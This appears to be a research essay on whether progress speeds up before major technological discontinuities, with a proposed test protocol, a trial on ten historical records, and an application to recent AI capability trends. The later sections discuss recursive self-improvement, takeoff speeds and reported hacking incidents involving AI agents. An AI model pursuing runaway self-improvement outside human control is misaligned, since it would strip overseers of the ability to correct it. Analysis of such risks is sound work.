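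A chance of 2% or even 14% is low, but it can still help someone decide which trends to investigate. Someone who followed 100 trends for a decade would expect about one large discontinuity. If 40% of ordinary decades contain an acceleration, about 40 of the trends would accelerate, and investigating them all would be little better than investigating trends at random. If only 5% do, about six trends would accelerate, and there would be a good chance that the one with the discontinuity was among them.

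## How could the claim be tested fairly?

The existing lists of advances cannot show how much more often progress speeds up before a major advance than at other times. A fair test needs advances that nobody chose with the answer in mind, and control dates to compare them with.

### Two lists with opposite biases

AI Impacts warns that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities because it was looking for them. That skew biases the sample against Korzekwa's claim, since the same improvement counts as a smaller discontinuity when earlier progress was faster.

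Suppose that 100 major advances each improve some metric tenfold. Before half of them, progress ran at a steady 1.5% a year, and before the other half it had sped up to 3%. A tenfold improvement equals 154 years of progress at the slower rate and 77 years at the faster one. A list of jumps worth at least 100 years would therefore contain all 50 advances that followed steady progress and none of the others. Progress sped up before 50% of the advances, but a test using only that list would put the figure at 0%, and a test using only the rejected candidates would put it at 100%.

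Korzekwa came close to using the rejected candidates, because he noticed the pattern among them. AI Impacts sorted less severely than in this example. It usually kept the older, slower rate after a single surprising jump, so a brief speed-up did little to keep an advance off its list.

The label "robust" adds to the bias against the pattern, because a recent speed-up makes it harder to identify the established trend. For example, the pyramid at Meidum, which followed Djoser's, was also a large discontinuity, but Grace did not count it as robust because Djoser's pyramid had made it unclear how the trend should continue.

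The scoring also has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because it excludes some advances that followed a standstill. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump scores zero.

### Sempere's 50 technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, including aviation, printing, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Wikipedia's editors may have favoured familiar subjects or subjects from the English-speaking world, but they probably did not choose them with abrupt progress in mind.

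For each technology he read a little, mostly the Wikipedia article, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity and how big it was. He didn't require numerical data, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts would have had to drop. He found 12 big discontinuities, 9 medium and 11 small, though he rated many of these 32 only "maybe". He thought the other 18 technologies probably had none. The big ones were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

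The twelve technologies were 24% of the 50. Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm a large, robust discontinuity in about a third of the twelve, because 32% of AI Impacts' trends had contained one. That left four technologies, or 8%. For technologies that do have a big discontinuity, he estimated a chance of about 1% a year, because the average wait, excluding printing, was 88 years from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. Counting from the first mention of each technology, which could be in antiquity, gave an average of 1,055 years and a chance of 0.1% a year.

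One commenter checked the assumption of a third against the eight technologies that both Sempere and AI Impacts had examined. Sempere had called seven of them big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three. That suggests a fraction closer to 43%, which would raise the estimate from 8% to 10%. Sempere replied, correctly, that eight cases were too few to distinguish 43% from a third. The commenter also pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies and so has more chances of a discontinuity than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, though medium ones were more common in the broad categories.

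Another commenter went through the twelve big cases and doubted several. Petroleum use took off after about 1850, but that doesn't show a jump in how well people could heat their homes or travel. For the transistor, Sempere chose the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. It was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and a third commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after its invention in 1959. These objections are fair, and they show how much the count depends on one person's judgement. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

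His study cannot test Korzekwa's claim as it stands, because he did not record how fast each technology had been improving beforehand. He also sometimes treated fast progress as the discontinuity itself. For example, he counted radar as a big discontinuity because it improved so quickly through several versions during the Second World War. Korzekwa could describe the same history as rapid progress leading up to an advance. The study's list of technologies is therefore more useful for a test than its judgments about which were discontinuities.

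### A protocol

The test also has to match the question. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes describing how technology progressed from asking how well people could have predicted it at the time, such as how often forecasters would have seen hints that a discontinuity was coming. AI Impacts concentrated on description, partly because it did not require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. Description is enough to test the historical reading of the claim, but the predictive reading also requires a simulated forecast.

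A test of both could run as follows:

1. Take a list of technologies that somebody compiled for another purpose. Ask two people who have not seen any performance data to name the major advance in each, if there was one, and to date its first working version. Keep every advance on the list, and report how many drop out for lack of data.
2. Write down the metric for each advance, the length of the windows, the scale and the range of cutoffs, and publish these choices before collecting data. Choose metrics that people already considered important before the advance.
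3. Collect each series with equal effort throughout, including the decades when nothing famous happened.
4. Draw control dates at random from the same series, with no major advance in the following ten years.
5. Calculate the acceleration ratio and the change in growth rate at every date, using only the records that existed by then.
6. Shuffle the dates to see how often coincidence would produce a difference as large as the real one.
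7. Report the misses, false alarms and likelihood ratio at every cutoff.

Step 3 corrects problems in the existing data. AI Impacts searched hardest for records just before suspected jumps. This made sense for measuring jumps, but it would make advances hard to compare with control dates. AI Impacts also dated an improvement to 2015 when it knew only that the improvement came between 2010 and 2015. That rule can move progress from the earlier window into the later one and create a false speed-up.

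Control dates should come from the same half-century as the advance where possible. Otherwise, the test may only show that advances and acceleration were both common in certain eras. Progress often speeds up soon after an advance, so including dates from that period raises the false alarm rate, but excluding them would hide some of the most misleading signals a forecaster would face. It is safest to include them and also report the result without them.

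Using only the records that existed at the time, as in step 5, is difficult. When the first aircraft crossed the Atlantic, steamship speeds looked as if they might be growing exponentially. Korzekwa notes that only later voyages made it clear the growth was linear. Records were also scattered across countries, and governments kept some secret. A commenter on Sempere's study argued that with enough archives and hindsight, a researcher can make almost any development look gradual, even if only a handful of specialists could have watched it happen. A data series that nobody could have assembled at the time can support the historical reading of the claim but not the predictive one.

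The shuffling in step 6 estimates how often a result at least as strong as the real one would occur if the advances had no connection with the speed-ups. Suppose there are three series, each with one advance and four control dates. Without a connection, the largest speed-up in a series is equally likely to fall on any of its five dates. The chance that it falls on the advance in all three series is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8%, so that result would be hard to dismiss as luck. With more data, a computer can reassign the label "advance" at random within each series thousands of times and count how often the shuffled hit rate exceeds the shuffled false alarm rate by at least as much as in the real data. Shuffling within each series prevents a few naturally erratic technologies from deciding the result.

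The results for every cutoff, reported as in step 7, can also be summarized as the chance that a randomly chosen advance followed a bigger speed-up than a randomly chosen control date. A signal with no predictive value would score 50%. The forecasts of jumps in electronic components scored only slightly higher on the equivalent measure.

### How many advances would it take?

The answer depends on how strong the pattern is. The table assumes that a speed-up precedes 13% of control dates, the rate that chance alone might produce with a cutoff of 2. It also assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists.

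| Advances that follow a speed-up | Likelihood ratio | Advances needed, with one control date each | Advances needed, with ten control dates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 440 | 230 |
| 26% | 2 | 145 | 70 |
| 40% | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 4 | 25 | 12 |

A dozen advances could reveal a strong pattern, but a modest one, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take about 70. Researchers can easily add control dates because these come from series they have already collected. However, even unlimited control dates would reduce the number of advances needed only from about 70 to about 63, so the number of advances is the main constraint.

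These figures treat the advances as independent. If several come from the same series or the same war, a test needs more of them. AI Impacts turned about ninety suggestions into 21 case studies, and at that rate a test with 70 usable advances would have to start from about 300 suggestions. Fewer may be enough, because AI Impacts never finished investigating around fifty of the ninety.

Several existing datasets could be used for the test. One is Béla Nagy's performance curve database, which LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* describes as perhaps the most systematic attempt to extrapolate technological trends from past data. Another is Farmer and Lafond's set of 53 cost series. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of research on models for such data. The component listings that M'Hamdi and Jeong used and the thousands of tasks in Yin and Wang's study offer far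 more cases, but nearly all of their improvements are too small to count as major advances.

Most of these series, however, follow a single technology. A series on the cost of solar panels starts after the solar panel was invented, so it can't show whether progress sped up beforehand. It might still help with a later advance in the same technology, but comparing two ten-year windows takes 20 years of data from before the advance, and many cost series are hardly longer than that. Singh and colleagues' estimates cover many technologies but give each one a single constant rate, so they can't show acceleration.

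AI Impacts' 38 trends are a better match because many of them follow a record across different technologies, such as ships, aircraft and missiles. This matters because Sempere placed the big discontinuity for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction at the very beginning of each technology, so any earlier series must come from whatever people used before.

### A trial on ten events

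AI Impacts' ten large, robust discontinuities can illustrate how scoring would work, but they cannot test the claim because the list is biased against it and the trial has no control dates. An event counts as accelerating if growth in its record metric rose by more than data errors could explain, using both ten-year and 20-year windows. It counts as not accelerating if growth fell, stayed flat or rose by less than that, and as unclear if the two windows give different results or the data are missing.

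| Event | Before the event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Unclear | Too few records to fill either window |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Accelerating | Warship growth rose with both windows |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Unclear | Dense records of ship speeds begin only in 1841 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Accelerating | The later window includes the first cable |
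| Paris Gun, 1918 | Unclear | Accounts of the previous altitude record conflict |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Not accelerating | The liner record had stood since 1909 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Unclear | The result depends on the type of bridge and the window |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Not accelerating | Any rise is smaller than the disagreement between tests |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Unclear | The two windows probably disagree |
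| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Accelerating | Growth rose with both windows |

The slowdown before the 1919 flight is fairly clear. The speed record for liners grew by about 1.8% a year from 1838 to 1884 and by 1.3% a year from 1884 to 1909, then stopped growing. Both rates use AI Impacts' speed of 18.6 knots for the *Oregon* in 1884.

The George Washington Bridge shows how much can depend on how a metric is defined. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* measures the distance between supports for five types of bridge and puts this bridge 132 years ahead of the trend. Among suspension bridges alone, progress had clearly sped up beforehand. According to Invention & Technology, in 1903 the Williamsburg Bridge set the record with a 1,600-foot span, only 4.5 feet longer than the Brooklyn Bridge's, and held it until 1924. By 1929 the record was about 1,850 feet. Growth in the record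 therefore rose from zero in the 1910s to about 1.5% a year in the decade before the George Washington Bridge.

But cantilever bridges had held the overall record for much of that time, with spans of 1,710 feet in Scotland in 1890 and 1,800 feet in Quebec in 1917. If they are included, growth slowed when measured over ten-year windows but sped up over 20-year ones. A forecaster tracking only suspension bridges would therefore have seen a warning that someone tracking all bridges could have missed.

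The missile case is unclear for a similar reason. If the fastest crossing speed was still 106 knots in 1937 and had reached 288 by 1947, an aircraft would have had to average about 780 knots, which is faster than sound, by 1957 for the ten-year ratio to exceed 1. AI Impacts found no supersonic crossing before Concorde's in 1973. With 20-year windows, about 430 knots would have been enough, and post-war jets could reach that.

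For the Paris Gun, even the record it broke is uncertain. Grace compares its 25-mile altitude with an earlier record of about one mile, also set by a German gun. AI Impacts' table of altitudes lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres, or about 4.5 miles, in 1803. The balloon is the right comparison if the metric covers any object that people have sent upwards, but we cannot tell from two balloon flights more than a century earlier how fast the record was growing by 1918.

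The second telegraph cable passes the test, but for a reason that would not have helped a forecaster much. The first cable appears as an enormous acceleration on a graph of message speeds, but it failed within weeks. Korzekwa notes that the second worked about as well as a good telegraph cable of its time. He thinks forecasters would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working, or when someone would pay for another attempt.

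Of the ten cases, three were accelerating, two were not, and five are unclear. The next table shows how much this tally changes depending on how the unclear cases are counted and on a few other choices. The lower figure in each range counts every unclear case as not accelerating, and the higher figure counts them all as accelerating.

| Cases included | Accelerating | Not accelerating | Unclear | Share that fits the pattern |
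|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% to 80% |
| Without the second cable and YBCO | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13% to 75% |
| Without the pyramid and the *Great Eastern* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25% to 75% |
| All ten, with the bomb as accelerating | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% to 90% |

The second row leaves out the two events whose speed-up came from the discovery or device immediately before them. The third row leaves out the types of record that Korzekwa mostly excludes. Every range includes 50%, so the trial cannot show whether most of these ten events followed a speed-up. Better data on the five unclear cases would narrow the ranges, but ten events would still be a small sample. The events are also not all independent, because four of them come from records for crossing the Atlantic.

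### Where the bomb would enter

Nuclear weapons would almost certainly appear on any blind list, but the date chosen in the first step could change their score. Sempere's entry for nuclear weapons lists two discontinuities, the first atomic bomb in 1945 and the more powerful hydrogen bomb. If the people dating the advances chose the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, the ten years before it would include the atomic bomb, and the case would count as one of the sharpest accelerations in history.

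If the date is 1945, the choice of metric matters most, because the weight of the heaviest bombs had risen rapidly but explosive power for a given weight had not. Step 2 would settle the metric before anyone saw the result.

The next choice is whether to count hexanitrobenzene. Under the predictive reading, step 5 probably excludes it even if German chemists made it in 1942, because few people outside Germany could have known. If it is excluded, the score depends on whether HMX dates from 1930 or the early 1940s.

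Comparing 1945 with control dates makes these disputes less important. Suppose researchers measure the change in growth at the start of 1945 and every tenth year back to 1875, using ten-year windows. If hexanitrobenzene counts and HMX dates from 1930, annual growth rose by 0.33 percentage points before the bomb. That is the second-largest rise of the eight dates, after 0.38 points in 1885. If hexanitrobenzene doesn't count because nobody had made it, annual growth fell by 0.24 points and the bomb ranks seventh. If HMX also dates from the early 1940s, the bomb returns to second place.

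The bomb alone can provide only weak evidence, because even if it ranked first among eight dates, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Any cutoff low enough to count the bomb as a success would also count 1885 as a false alarm. The record had risen in 1875 for the first time in almost thirty years, but no great advance in explosives followed in the next decade.

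## What does the pattern say about the recent speed-up in AI?

At the end of his post, Korzekwa wrote that if AI followed the patterns he had seen elsewhere, progress before an important new capability would be "more likely to be accelerating than it is to be stagnant". The notable advances just before that capability might not lead directly to it, just as the argon flash did not lead to the laser. He doubted that AI would follow the usual course of technology and offered the patterns only as a starting point.

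His wording leaves out steady exponential growth, which is common in other technologies and described AI well for several years. AI is clearly not stagnant, but it is harder to tell whether its progress has sped up.

### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

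METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an acceleration ratio of 1.9.

However, the tasks changed between the two estimates. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so growth looked 26% faster even though the models were mostly the same. The tasks changed again for the November estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable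 Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, but an error that doubles every horizon does not change the growth rate.

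A proper acceleration ratio needs equal windows and one set of tasks. METR's January measurements allow a rough version:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 or 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

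With two consecutive 14-month windows ending in July 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5 or 6 and then to 121, so the ratio of the second window's exponential growth rate to the first's is between 6 and 9. With nine-month windows ending in late November 2025, the horizon rose from 5 or 6 minutes to 60 and then to 320, and the ratio is only 0.7. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, which makes the ratio 1.4.

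These results differ so much because most of the speed-up happened at one time. Growth was slow for a year after GPT-4 and very fast from mid-2024, so a window shows a huge acceleration if it starts before the change and none if it starts after.

This metric shows little sign of a second speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January update, put growth at about ten times a year, compared with three times a year before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

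### Did everything speed up?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four metrics, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Curves that allowed for a speed-up predicted better than one with a constant rate since 2023 on three of the metrics: METR's horizons, a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

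A pair of straight lines fitted all three best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data do not show whether progress changed once or is still speeding up.

The fourth metric showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that gives models five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this metric from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result suggests that progress is uneven, because the three metrics that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's newer tasks also suggest uneven progress. When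 models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements, and these disagree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Each doubling of the time horizon has corresponded to about five points on such an index, so the points behave like logarithms and 1.9 is comparable with an acceleration ratio. The time windows differ in length, though, at one year and about a year and a half.

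The difference is smaller at OpenAI. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but it compares one company with the whole field, and the periods overlap.

The result at Anthropic also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with no change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A forecaster without inside access would be in much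 the same position as someone counting published papers on fission in 1940.

Explosives can be compared by energy per kilogram, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. A change in the growth rate of any of these numbers may therefore come from the test instead of the technology. The choice of measure can matter a lot. OpenAI's figures on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, measure how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. During the almost three years when it barely changed, METR's horizons grew faster than ever.

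AI appears less capable in work inside the companies than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models complete real research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 41 and 33 times as long. AI could still be improving rapidly, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on tasks of two to four hours from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, though the tasks that staff give them may also have changed. According to Naam, Google DeepMind has published its figures for only one period, so they can't show whether its progress has sped up.

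### What the speed-up supports

Progress on most of these metrics has accelerated since 2023, which is what Korzekwa expected to see before an important new AI capability. This is weak evidence that one is coming. A ratio of 1.9 is just below the cutoff of 2 used earlier, and even a signal twice as common before large discontinuities as at other times would raise a 1% chance of one to only about 2%.

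The timing also fits the opposite pattern, in which progress speeds up after an advance. If reasoning models were a major advance, the faster growth since 2024 resembles the rise in superconducting temperatures after 1986. YBCO followed quickly, and a few years later a long standstill began.

Investment is another possible cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up with its rivals. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build models, was not the reason at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain and warned that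 growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both findings could be right if much of the new money was spent on staff, experiments and AI assistance instead of larger training runs.

AI may also keep accelerating for years through a series of better models, without any single event that historians would call a major advance. Korzekwa's pattern concerns discrete events, so the speed-up would then count as neither a hit nor a false alarm. Anyone who wants to use AI to test the pattern should name the advance beforehand, such as a system that carries out all AI research without human help, and set a date by which it must arrive.

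AI Impacts' test for discontinuities wouldn't settle whether AI had made a major advance, because an AI system could transform the world and still fall on the existing trend, much as the laser did after the argon flash. Its investigation found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a 2012 competition. On METR's metric, such a jump is now almost impossible. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is a ten-billion-fold improvement, so a model would have to go from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take tens of millions of years.

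### Would anyone recognize the warning?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, have long disagreed about how much warning to expect. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. A worse version is almost always easier to make, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make it first. He therefore expected AI to have large economic effects before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

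Christiano called nuclear weapons probably the best counterexample to his argument, but he thought there were strong reasons for the jump: nuclear energy is concentrated, a bomb needs a critical mass, and success in war depends heavily on energy density. His case for a gradual approach to powerful AI therefore depends on the assumption that AI has no similar jump. The steady release of better models since GPT-4 supports his case so far, but it can't rule out a large next step.

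Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about how people react to AI progress. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no development short of artificial general intelligence itself would make it similarly acceptable to react to AI. One of his examples was Fermi, who doubted in 1939 that a chain reaction could be achieved and produced one three years later. Yudkowsky accepted that there were signs in hindsight, but said that people at the time either didn't recognize them or were very unsure.

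These arguments are compatible, since many weaker systems can exist without people agreeing on what they mean. The discovery of fission was this kind of warning, because Szilard and Fermi drew opposite conclusions from it.

The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic supports Yudkowsky on this point. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. One sceptic replied that the report was missing too much. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the report should have surprised nobody, but worried that some people were overreacting. But warnings can lead to action without general agreement. The Indian Express reports that after several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief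 executive called for a voluntary slowdown and three rival companies supported him, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the US president disagreed.

When OpenAI published its measurements of pretraining, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Even someone who forecast the curve perfectly, including any acceleration, wouldn't know when it would reach a dangerous capability.

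### Two different nuclear analogies

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may mean the 1945 jump in the explosives record, or they may mean a single pile of uranium, which does very little until it reaches critical mass and then reacts faster than anyone can intervene. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's analogy is to the uranium pile. As she explains it, AI might similarly reach a level of intelligence at which each improvement sets off further improvements, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

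Neither analogy implies the other. The record jumped because of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, yet their power rose slowly from one invention to the next. Accepting the pile as a model for AI therefore gives no reason yet to expect a 7,000-year jump, though a runaway remains possible without one.

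The analogies also differ in the warning they would give. The explosives record barely moved before 1945. A pile, however, gives a measurable signal as it approaches the critical point. If each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, and *k* is below 1, the pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by

1/(1 − *k*).

The multiplication is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Fermi's team counted neutrons as it added layers to the pile in 1942, and could calculate in advance roughly when the reaction would sustain itself.

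AI research may now be giving a similar signal. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, it has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. In the simplest version of the analogy, where each unit of progress leads to *k* further units, that corresponds to a *k* of about 0.4. At that level, the feedback speeds up progress but can't sustain itself. The figure is only illustrative, because it depends on METR's uncertain estimates and assumes that *k* stays constant.

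Whether *k* is rising matters more than its present value. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into stages in which more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. His view of the second changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments has not prevented a doubling so far but could still hold research back later. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating by itself.
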